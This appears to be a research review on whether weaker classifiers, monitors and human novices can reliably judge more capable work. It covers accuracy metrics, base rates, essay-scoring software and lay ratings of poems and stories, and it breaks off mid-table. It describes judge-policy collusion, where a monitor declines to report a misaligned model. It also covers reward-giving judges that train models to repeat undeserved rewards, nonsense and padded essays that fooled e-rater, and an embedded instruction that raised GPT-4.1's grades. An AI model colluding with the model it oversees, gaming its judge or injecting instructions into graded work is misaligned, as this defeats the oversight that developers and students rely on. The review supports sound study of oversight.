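# Can weaker classifiers reliably judge the outputs of far more capable models?

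## What a judge does and how its accuracy is measured

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, cannot pay people to read everything those systems write, so they use other models to do much of the checking. One model blocks harmful replies, another watches an agent for misbehaviour, and another marks answers right or wrong. The checking model is usually smaller and cheaper than the model it checks. Here, a *judge* is any person or model that decides whether a piece of work is good or acceptable, and the *overseen model* is the model whose outputs the judge examines. The *capability gap* is how much better the overseen model is than the judge at the task. A small gap may do no harm, but if the gap is large, the judge may keep giving confident verdicts that no longer match the quality of the work. The same worry arises with human novices who rate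 essays or surgery.

### Guardrails, monitors, verifiers and reward-giving judges

A *guardrail model* is a small classifier that labels a prompt or an output as allowed or not allowed under a policy. In a typical template, from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), the model receives a list of unsafe content categories and a conversation. It must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and name any violated categories on the second. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system whose guardrail emits a single token, allow or block. That token is based on a probability, which operators often use directly. Pham, Vu and colleagues point out in *UNIGUARD* (2026) that a guardrail works as a router that blocks some cases, passes others and defers the doubtful ones to a further check. Their own guardrail has 600 million parameters, far fewer than the models it would guard.

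A *monitor* reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave each monitor the task request with either the solution or a record of the agent's steps, and asked whether anything in it counted as misbehaviour under the task's terms. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor instead estimates the probability that a transcript should be flagged. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) distinguishes monitors that see only the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), those that see only its actions and final answer, and those that see everything.

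A *verifier* decides whether an answer to a problem is correct without seeing the reference answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) write this as a function V(x, r), which takes a problem x and a response r and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The verifiers they study write out their own reasoning about the solution before giving a verdict. Developers have the overseen model produce many candidate answers and keep only those the verifier accepts.

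The last kind of judge provides rewards during training. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a label or score, and the training procedure adjusts the overseen model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the case where this judge is weaker than the model that wrote the answers. A guardrail's mistake lets one bad output through, but a recurring mistake by a reward-giving judge trains the overseen model to repeat whatever earned the undeserved reward.

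### Why the judge is often the weaker model

The plainest reason to use a weaker judge is cost. A judge that reads all traffic adds to the cost of running the overseen model, and *PGuard* (2026) found that serving a second large guard model raised the total to as much as 2.7 times the cost of the unguarded model. Smaller judges are much cheaper to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers from one model family that used roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as the largest model. Yang and colleagues, also because of cost, mainly tested monitors priced below $10 per million output tokens.

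A guardrail that runs on every request and response must also be fast enough that users don't notice a delay. *Persona Guardrail* therefore sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of its system's calls. A large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict could not meet that target.

If a model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend, an equally capable judge might share those aims and choose not to report bad behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, calls this judge-policy collusion and suggests two remedies. Developers can use a previous-generation model that they have already aligned to judge the next generation, or they can use a judge too limited to collude and confirm the limitation by testing its strategic reasoning and its awareness of its own situation. Both remedies make the judge more trustworthy by using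 a less capable model. According to the report, cheap judges "will typically be weaker than the AI systems they oversee".

A judge doesn't have to be weaker than the model it judges. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as their standard monitor, which was at least as strong as many of the models whose outputs it read. Many systems combine weak and strong judges in a cascade, where a judge that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade that guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. It reduced the added compute from 23.7% in the company's earlier system to about 1%. The weak judge still matters in a cascade because the strong one never reads what the weak one doesn't flag.

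A weaker judge has one real advantage in that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them is easy. A large part of the open question is how far this asymmetry extends beyond arithmetic.

### Agreement is not accuracy

*Reliability* is how consistently judgements agree with each other, across raters or repetitions. *Validity* is how far judgements track the quality they are supposed to measure. If five people marking a quiz all accept Sydney as the capital of Australia, their judgements of that answer are perfectly reliable but not valid. Measuring reliability requires only a second judgement of the same answer, while measuring validity requires *ground truth*, the correct verdict known from a source other than the judge (an atlas, in this case).

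Adding raters improves reliability in a predictable way. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula in 1910. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.5, two raters reach a reliability of 0.67, five reach 0.83 and ten reach 0.91. Real panels can follow the formula closely. In *Better Together*, a study of raters who scored reports against the quality standards of US intelligence agencies, the average of two raters had a reliability of 0.498, three raters 0.608 and fifteen 0.897. The two-rater figure implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.33, from which the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen.

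The formula does not guarantee validity. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the true quality of the work, an error that all the raters share, and an error private to the rater. If the true quality and the shared error each have a variance of 1 and the private error has a variance of 2, two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, since half of the total variance is common to both. Averaging over more raters shrinks the private error towards zero, so reliability rises towards 1. But the shared error does not shrink, so the correlation between the panel's average and the true quality stays below 0.71, however many raters are added.

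*Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that as a test grows longer, its reliability approaches 1 at the Spearman-Brown rate even if the questions measure different things. High reliability means that another test drawn from the same pool of questions would rank people in much the same order, but not necessarily by the skill the test was meant to measure. The Spearman-Brown prediction also assumes a supply of similar raters, who may not be available. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a child's parents, since a researcher cannot add a third or fourth parent.

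The same limit applies to machine judges. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own probability, α, of getting past the verifier. A wrong answer with α = 0.5 passes five independent checks about 3% of the time, so repetition helps a great deal. A wrong answer in the verifier's blind spot has α close to 1, so repetition barely helps. Unanimous approval from different models that share the blind spot also adds almost nothing, although it looks like strong evidence.

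### Catch rates and false alarms

For a judge that answers yes or no, the basic measures come from four counts: bad outputs flagged, bad outputs missed, good outputs flagged and good outputs passed. The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs the judge flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it passes. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs it flags. Neither the catch rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a judge that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

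*Balanced accuracy* averages the catch rate and the share of good outputs accepted. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as chance. Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would give that judge 99.9% when only one output in a thousand is bad. Guan and colleagues multiply the two rates instead of averaging them, so a judge that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that does well on only one rate gets a low score.

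Papers name these quantities in conflicting ways, mostly because they define "positive" differently. In work on verifiers, a true positive is usually a correct answer that the verifier accepted, while in work on monitors it is a violation that the monitor flagged. However, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, treats invented references as the positives and reports a "detection rate" for them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misbehaviour, uses the medical terms sensitivity and specificity.

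| Work | What counts as "positive" | Catch rate appears as | False alarm rate appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | a correct answer | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* | a correct answer | 1 − false-accept rate | 1 − true-accept rate |
| *HALLMARK* | an invented citation | detection rate | false positive rate |
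| Yang and colleagues | misbehaviour | 1 − miss rate | false alarm rate |
| Guan and colleagues | the behaviour the monitor looks for | true positive rate, recall or sensitivity | 1 − true negative rate |
| *PreAct-Bench* | a malicious sequence of actions | sensitivity | 1 − specificity |

A verifier's "true positive rate" of 95% means that it accepts 95% of correct answers, because "positive" here refers to a correct answer rather than an error. The rate doesn't measure how many errors the verifier catches.

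Many judges return a score, and an output is flagged if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also raises more false alarms. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

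The AUC can overstate how useful a judge is in practice. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of good outputs will use only the leftmost 1% of the plot, and two judges with equal AUCs may differ widely there. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ordinary AUC unreliable for this reason, so they compute the area on a logarithmic scale, over false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The *Matthews correlation* is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Let TP stand for bad outputs flagged, FN for bad outputs missed, FP for good outputs flagged and TN for good outputs passed. Then

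MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), like balanced accuracy, requires a fixed threshold. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer it to balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, and Chicco and Jurman (2023) would also replace the AUC with it in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. Whether that advice suits the study of weak judges depends on how common bad outputs are.

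### When bad outputs are rare

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are in fact bad. Take a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and run the judge on 100,000 outputs. Of the 100 bad ones, it flags 90. Of the 99,900 good ones, it flags 1,998. That makes 2,088 flags, of which 90 are real, or about 4%. The general formula for this share, the *precision*, is

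precision = b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f),

where b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate.

A higher catch rate barely improves precision. Even a judge that caught all 100 bad outputs would have a precision below 5%. For half its flags to be correct, the judge in the example would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case with the same base rate and catch rate, in which cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

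A judge's precision depends on how common genuine cases are, so precision measured on one collection of cases may not hold on another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. In two, where 100% and 82% of the cases were genuine, its precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, where 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by the base-rate formula. Base rates in deployment can be far lower. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them planted by the company's testers.

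A judge with low precision can still be useful if its flags only send cases to a second check. In the example, a stronger judge could check the 2,088 flagged outputs and remove most of the false flags, with a fiftieth of the work of reading every output. But it would never see the 10 bad outputs that the first judge missed. *PGuard* reports the same pattern in its cascade, where the second stage's entire gain was in precision and the catch rate could not exceed that of the first stage.

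The Matthews correlation also changes with the base rate. The judge in the example scores 0.88 on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, but 0.19 on the traffic with 1 bad output in 1,000, although its catch rate and false alarm rate are the same. Its balanced accuracy is 94% in both cases. The drop is useful to an operator deciding how many reviewers to hire, but it makes comparisons across overseen models harder because models differ in how often they go wrong. Guan and colleagues reject accuracy and F1 (a common score that combines precision with the catch rate) because a change in the overseen model's error rate would look like a change in how well the monitor reads it.

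That confusion is especially likely when the overseen model is improving. If its bad outputs fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the judge's precision drops from about 4% to under 0.5%, even if the judge still catches the same share of bad outputs and rejects the same share of good ones. The catch rate doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are, but a judge can always raise it by allowing more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate fixed. For a judge that returns scores, this means resetting the threshold for each overseen model so that the judge rejects the same share of that model's good outputs, say 1%. For a judge that returns only a verdict, it means considering both rates together. An experiment can then test weak judges by measuring how the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate changes as the overseen model improves.

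## Scoring essays with newly trained raters and with software

Testing organisations have needed cheap judges for much longer than AI companies. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, produced more than 1.3 million essays in a single year. To score so many, testing programmes hire people who may never have marked an essay and train them quickly, and some programmes also use software. Researchers have studied the accuracy of both the raters and the software for decades.

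### How programmes train and certify raters

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes how raters were trained for an American programme that tested about 1.7 million school pupils in 2017. Recruits needed a four-year degree. They first studied a *rubric*, which sets out what a response must contain to earn each score, and then benchmark responses illustrating each score. Next they practised on further responses and received feedback. To qualify, a recruit had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of the ten responses in one of two sets. A recruit who gave any response a score two points off the correct one failed that set.

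The checks continued once live scoring began. Experts had already scored 5% of the responses, and the system mixed these in with the rest so raters could not identify them. Another 15% went to two raters independently. The pre-scored responses measured validity, with the experts' scores as ground truth, while the double scoring measured only reliability. Developers can test AI judges similarly by planting cases whose correct verdict they already know.

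*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016) tested how well people could score essays after very little training. The study recruited 48 people without substantial grading experience through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each scored 20 essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and saw the correct score after each one. The correct scores came from averaging the scores of 16 experienced raters, who had all scored essays of this type for at least nine months. The session took 32 minutes on average and doubled as a certification test, which 18 people passed. Fourteen of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback, and Attali compared their scores with those of the 16 experienced raters.

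| | 14 newly trained raters | 16 experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the correct scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variance due to differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variance due to some raters being harsher than others | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variance | 34% | 27% |

The first row favours the experienced raters because their own scores were used to calculate the correct scores. Two other checks did not have that flaw. Attali correlated each rater's scores with the same test takers' results on a second essay and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, and found no significant difference between the groups. The newly trained raters also relied less on essay length than the experienced raters did, although length is the easiest thing for an unqualified or bored rater to judge by.

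Half an hour is too short to learn what good writing is. Attali suggests that the feedback taught people where the boundaries between scores lay. In a 1961 study by Carlton, Diederich and French, 53 readers scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale without any training, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. Attali's 14 novices never gave an essay more than three different scores. (The comparison flatters them somewhat, since there were fewer of them and their scale was shorter.)

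Selection mattered as well as training. Fewer than 40% of the recruits passed the test, and even among those who did, points earned in the training session correlated at 0.73 with later scoring accuracy. A programme that gave everyone the same half-hour of training but skipped the test would have had much worse raters.

### What makes a rater accurate

Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters had given to pre-scored short written responses on a scale from 0 to 2. The analysis left out full essays. The average rater was one point off on about one in seven responses. Differences between raters accounted for 3% of the variation in error, while differences between responses accounted for 22%. Most of the rest had no identified cause.

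Raters' scoring experience, level of education and current work as teachers made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Performance on the qualifying test made a small difference. Raters who had made a two-point error while qualifying were later off by an extra 0.02 points per response, compared with an average error of about 0.16. Everyone in the data had a degree and had passed the test, so the result provides little evidence about people who would have failed it.

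Palermo also reviews English examination studies with similar findings. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2009) and Meadows and Billington (2010) both found that markers of English papers were about equally accurate despite very different backgrounds, although Meadows and Billington found experienced markers slightly more consistent than people without subject knowledge or teaching experience. Leckie and Baird (2011) found similar overall accuracy among novices, experienced markers and team leaders, but individuals' accuracy varied over time. However, in a biology study, Suto and colleagues (2011) found that the link between markers' education and their accuracy depended on how demanding an answer was to mark, so background may matter more on difficult material.

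One explanation for the small effect of experience is that novices already look at roughly the right things. In *Expert/Novice Differences in the Focus and Procedures Used by Essay Scorers* (Wolfe and Kao, 1996), 36 scorers thought aloud while scoring 24 essays. The most proficient scorers worked more fluently, but there was little evidence that they focused on different content.

The raters in these studies were new to scoring, but they had been reading and writing for most of their lives and were usually better writers than the students they scored. A weak AI judge lacks that advantage. An adult with a degree can see what is wrong with a twelve-year-old's argument without training in assessment. The gap in ability was probably smaller in Attali's study, where the essays came from a college-level test, but most of the people who passed the training had degrees too. The studies show that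 brief training can replace months of scoring experience, but not whether it can help someone judge writing well beyond their own ability. Untrained judges of poems and surgery, who often could not do the work themselves, are closer to that situation.

The programmes also depended on experts to set the benchmark scores. If the model being judged is better at a task than any available person, nobody can set those scores with the same confidence.

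In Palermo's data, raters made larger errors on responses with more sophisticated vocabulary and more varied sentences, which may be a sign that writing gets harder to score as it becomes more sophisticated. But they also made slightly larger errors on the work of the youngest pupils, whose odd answers were harder to match to the rubric. So a response can be hard to judge because it is unusual, even if its writer is much less capable than the judge.

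### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Zhang lists drift and severity among the common errors of human raters. *Drift* is a change in a rater's standards over time. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters would give the same work. This is unfair to students because equally good essays can get different scores depending on who reads them.

The standard correction is the many-facet Rasch model. The basic Rasch model predicts a person's result from two things, the person's ability and the difficulty of the task. As Eckes (2009) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, the extended version adds further variables, or facets, such as the severity of the rater. For a single group of tasks, the formula in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* becomes

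log(P<sub>nijk</sub> / P<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>) = B<sub>n</sub> − D<sub>i</sub> − C<sub>j</sub> − F<sub>k</sub>.

Here P<sub>nijk</sub> is the probability that rater j gives person n a score of k on task i. B<sub>n</sub> is the person's ability, D<sub>i</sub> the difficulty of the task, C<sub>j</sub> the rater's severity, and F<sub>k</sub> the difficulty of getting a score of k instead of k − 1.

For example, two students might both have an ability of 1 and take pass-or-fail tasks for which D and F are both zero, so that their log-odds of passing are B − C. A harsh rater with a severity of 1 scores all of the first student's work, so the log-odds are 0 and the pass rate is 50%. A lenient rater with a severity of −1 scores all of the second student's work, so the log-odds are 2 and the pass rate is 88%. The second student looks far better on raw scores, but if the two raters have also scored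 some of the same work, the model can estimate that their severities are 2 units apart, and it then gives both students an ability of 1. A programme can correct for drift in the same way by estimating each rater's severity separately for each week.

The model cannot correct the scores of a rater who attends to the wrong thing. It has one severity number per rater, so it can only raise all of that rater's scores or lower them all. If a rater ignores the argument and rewards length, a long, empty essay still ranks above a short, good one after the correction. An analyst may notice that this rater's pattern of scores doesn't fit everyone else's. But if every rater rewards length, nobody stands out, and the model treats writing long essays as part of the students' ability. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove this shared error either.

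### Scoring by length and vocabulary

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s, when Ellis Page built Project Essay Grade. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system predicted human raters' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Page knew that these features were only stand-ins. A computer of the time could count how many of an essay's words were not on a list of common words, but it could not tell whether the writer had chosen the right ones.

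Later systems added more features but kept the basic method. Developers took a large collection of essays that people had already scored, measured the features of each, and looked for the weights that made

predicted score = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>m</sub>x<sub>m</sub>

match the human scores as closely as possible, where each x is a feature and each w its weight. The best-known of these systems is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation that runs the GRE. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes how its second version measured vocabulary by the rarity and average length of the words. For organisation and development, it counted the essay's main parts, which were roughly its paragraphs, and measured how long they were.

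Essay-scoring software was an early case of a simple classifier grading far more capable writers. The software could not have written any of the essays it scored, and it could not check whether a claim was true or an argument made sense. Yet Burstein and Chodorow reported in 1999 that e-rater's scores agreed with those of human readers about 92% of the time, as often as human readers agreed with each other.

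In ordinary essays, features such as length and rare words correlate with quality. A student who has more to say in half an hour usually writes more, and one who reads widely tends to use rarer words. Perelman compares these features to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read but may have bought the books just to fill the shelves.

High agreement can also be less impressive than it sounds. A common measure counts two scores as agreeing if they are no more than one point apart. The experienced raters in Attali's study gave 89% of their scores as 3, 4 or 5, so a program that gave every essay a 4 without reading it would have agreed with them 89% of the time by this measure.

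### Writing to fool the software

*Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) tested the software on essays that people had written to mislead it. One very long essay repeated several paragraphs 37 times. As Zhang recounts, e-rater gave it the highest possible score and human raters gave it the lowest. Length normally goes with quality, but in this essay it did not, which misled the software but not the human raters.

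ETS responded by having later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition so that the essays went directly to human raters, according to a 2014 chapter with the same title by Powers, Burstein and colleagues.

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates made a more thorough attack with a program they built called BABEL. Given one to three keywords, it produced fluent, nonsensical essays, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." All four scoring systems they could access gave its essays high scores. Perelman submitted 38 of them to an ETS practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scored them between 4 and 6 out of 6. Sixteen received a 6, and all but two of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

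ETS researchers then developed a flag for BABEL essays, which they described in 2018. Perelman points out that the updated e-rater still gave many of the flagged essays good scores. In one set of 20,000, about three quarters received a 5. The flag recognised text from one generator, so a student who had memorised rare words and learned to pad paragraphs would not trigger it. The scoring method still took no account of meaning.

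Perelman had long criticized automated scoring, and the practice site used no human readers. In the real GRE, at least one trained person scored every essay, so pure nonsense would not have earned a high mark. When ETS researchers made a smaller change, replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones, scores rose only modestly.

Real exams showed signs of a similar problem, though. On one GRE task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because their students memorised long, well-written passages that only loosely fitted the question. These students had at most a few attempts at the exam, whereas a language model can have many thousands of attempts scored by its judge during training.

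### Language models as essay raters

Large language models can follow an argument, so some of the old tricks for raising an essay's score no longer work on them. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model and found that padding a response with meaningless text did not raise its score. Duplicating text, which had raised scores in older systems, generally lowered them in this one. Simpler words and shorter sentences made little or no difference.

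Language models can be manipulated by instructions in the essay itself, which e-rater could not follow. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers inserted one sentence addressed to the grader into each of 100 school essays. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored every essay higher, by an average of 6.4 points on a 27-point scale.

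Even when nobody is trying to cheat, language models' agreement with human raters on essay scores varies widely. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to 2025, most of which reported *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match and that penalises large disagreements most. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models bunched their marks in the middle of the scale. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, the models gave failing and third-class work 11.6 points too many and first-class work 11.9 points too few.

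Some of that bunching comes from errors in the human scores. An essay with a very high score is more likely than most to have had a generous rater, so even a perfect judge would tend to score it lower. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) separated this effect from real bunching by using essays with two human scores. The first was used to sort the essays by quality, and the second was compared with the models' scores. The bunching remained in two of four essay sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the last, so it is real in some settings but not in all.

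The training that works for people did little for these models. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of the marking instructions. Supplying the full rubric, which is where human training starts, improved none of the three models and made Gemini clearly less accurate. Telling the models to stop bunching marks in the middle didn't improve any of them either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

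Surface features may still influence language models more than people. In the same study, linguistic measures and the student's university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks, but only 11.1% in human marks. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable link to human marks. This is a correlation, and *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* found little effect when it changed such features directly, though in a different system and on different material. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the GPT and Llama families gave higher marks than people did to short, underdeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer ones with minor errors in spelling or grammar.

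Models differ in severity much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores and the harshest scored 189 points below them. On a set of English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Other researchers have found different gaps between models and people. In *Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (2026), the AI systems gave higher scores than people did, and in *Judging the Judges*, a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

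A model's scoring can also change abruptly when a company replaces one version with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a school had switched versions halfway through a year, its students' writing would have appeared to get much worse.

A capability gap cannot explain these results. Frontier models, unlike e-rater, probably write better than most of the students whose essays they scored. But a highly capable judge can still apply a different standard from the one its users have in mind. In Sunkavalli's study, the more expensive models were only slightly better at ranking essays as people did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.56, and the cheap Amazon Nova Lite had the lowest, at 0.47. The actual scores from several cheaper models were closer to the human scores because those models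 marked less severely.

Calibration helps with part of this. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove each model's average offset, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which correcting for severity can't fix. The effect on students was larger near a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. After calibration, it still misclassified about a quarter of all essays, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%.

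## Lay judgements of poems, stories and surgery

People who score school essays get training, a rubric and a qualifying test, and they usually write better than the pupils they mark. Researchers have also studied judges without those advantages, who know little about the work they are judging and in some cases could not do it themselves. In most of these studies, experts rated the same work, and researchers compared the lay judgements with the experts' ratings.

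### Students and published poets

Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in a field independently rate a set of works relative to one another. They get no criteria or training because the method relies on their existing sense of quality. Experts are expensive and hard to find, so some researchers have used students instead. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether students could replace experts.

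Students at two American universities, 205 in all, had ten minutes to write a science-fiction haiku, a poem whose stanzas have three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The raters were asked to read every poem twice, first to sort the poems into low, medium and high, then to score them from 1 to 6. They were supposed to spread their scores about evenly over the six levels and did not have to explain their scores.

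The students' average scores correlated with the poets' at only 0.216. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the two groups would have preferred the same poem in about 57% of pairs of poems, compared with 50% by chance.

The students' panel was more reliable than the poets' (0.935 against 0.832) only because it had ten times as many members. Kaufman and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a panel of ten students, and got 0.575. The same formula gives about 0.12 for a single student and 0.33 for a single poet.

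The paper lists a highest average student score of 6.88, although the scale ended at 6. The students' higher mean score (4.47, against the poets' 3.09) may therefore come from an error or a different scale. The low correlation is less doubtful, because stretching one group's whole scale would not change it.

### Why more students would not have helped

Two sets of ratings can correlate weakly just because both are noisy, even if they measure the same thing. The *correction for attenuation*, another of Charles Spearman's formulas, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise. Treat each panel's average score as a stable part plus random noise, with the two panels' noise independent. The noise makes each panel's scores more spread out, but it adds nothing to the covariance between them. A panel's reliability is the stable part's share of its variance, so the standard deviation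 of the stable part is the square root of the reliability times that of the scores. The correlation between the stable parts is therefore

r<sub>corrected</sub> = r<sub>xy</sub> / √(r<sub>xx</sub> · r<sub>yy</sub>),

where r<sub>xy</sub> is the observed correlation and r<sub>xx</sub> and r<sub>yy</sub> are the two reliabilities. For the poems this gives 0.216 / √(0.935 × 0.832), or about 0.24.

So noise explains almost none of the disagreement. If the students and the poets had shared the same taste and differed only through random error, their averages would have correlated at about 0.88. The formula also predicts that ten students would have correlated with the poets at about 0.17, and an unlimited number at 0.223, barely above what 106 students achieved.

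The students' panel was too reliable for them to have been answering at random. They shared a standard that differed from the poets', and Kaufman and colleagues did not establish what it was. If the poets are right about the poems, the students shared an error that averaging their ratings cannot remove.

### Short stories and films

Students did much better with fiction. For *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) collected 203 stories that students had written in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "execution". Ten writers, most with graduate degrees in creative writing or English, and 106 students rated the stories. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71, which implies they would prefer the same story in about 75% of pairs.

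The students were no more consistent about stories than about poems. Ratings from ten students would have had a reliability of 0.533 on the stories and 0.575 on the poems. A researcher who checked only agreement among the students would have trusted their ratings of poems slightly more, even though those ratings were far less accurate by the experts' standard.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the difference, because more people read fiction than poetry. They mention the psychologist Dean Simonton's related argument that an average person would struggle to evaluate the creativity of a mathematical proof.

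Films are a problem for this explanation. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, describe a study by Plucker and colleagues in which 129 college students rated 680 films. Students have presumably seen plenty of films, but their ratings correlated with those of professional critics at only 0.43. Ratings on a website popular with film enthusiasts correlated at 0.65 with the students' and 0.72 with the critics'. The students were the least consistent of the three groups, so noise may have lowered their correlation with the critics. They may also want different things from a film than critics do, and watching more films would not necessarily change that.

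### What partial expertise buys

People with some background in a field often come much closer to the experts. *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?* (Kaufman, Gentile and Baer, 2005) had eight teenagers from a summer arts school, whose writing programme accepted 10% of applicants, rate 28 poems and 27 stories by eighth graders (about 13 years old). Thirteen experts rated the same work: four teachers, four published writers and five psychologists who studied creativity.

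| Judges | Work | Correlation with experts | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 students | college students' poems | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 106 students | college students' stories | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 8 gifted young writers | eighth graders' poems | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 8 gifted young writers | eighth graders' stories | 0.77 | 0.95 |

After the correction, the gifted teenagers' taste was almost the same as the experts', though the figures are rough because there were fewer than 30 works of each kind. Eight of the teenagers did better on poetry than 106 ordinary college students. However, the teenagers were judging younger and mostly weaker writers, which is easier than a weak AI judging a stronger one.

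The college students in the poem study were rating ten-minute poems by other students, so the writers didn't outclass them either. But the student judges lacked the poets' knowledge of poetry. A judge can therefore fail even when they are as able as the author.

Kaufman, Baer and other colleagues later tested how much background is enough. For *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), they gave the same short stories to four groups of nine to twelve people who knew more than ordinary students but were not recognised experts.

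| Group | Correlation with professional writers |
|---|---|
| Students doing research on creativity | 0.91 |
| Working English teachers | 0.86 |
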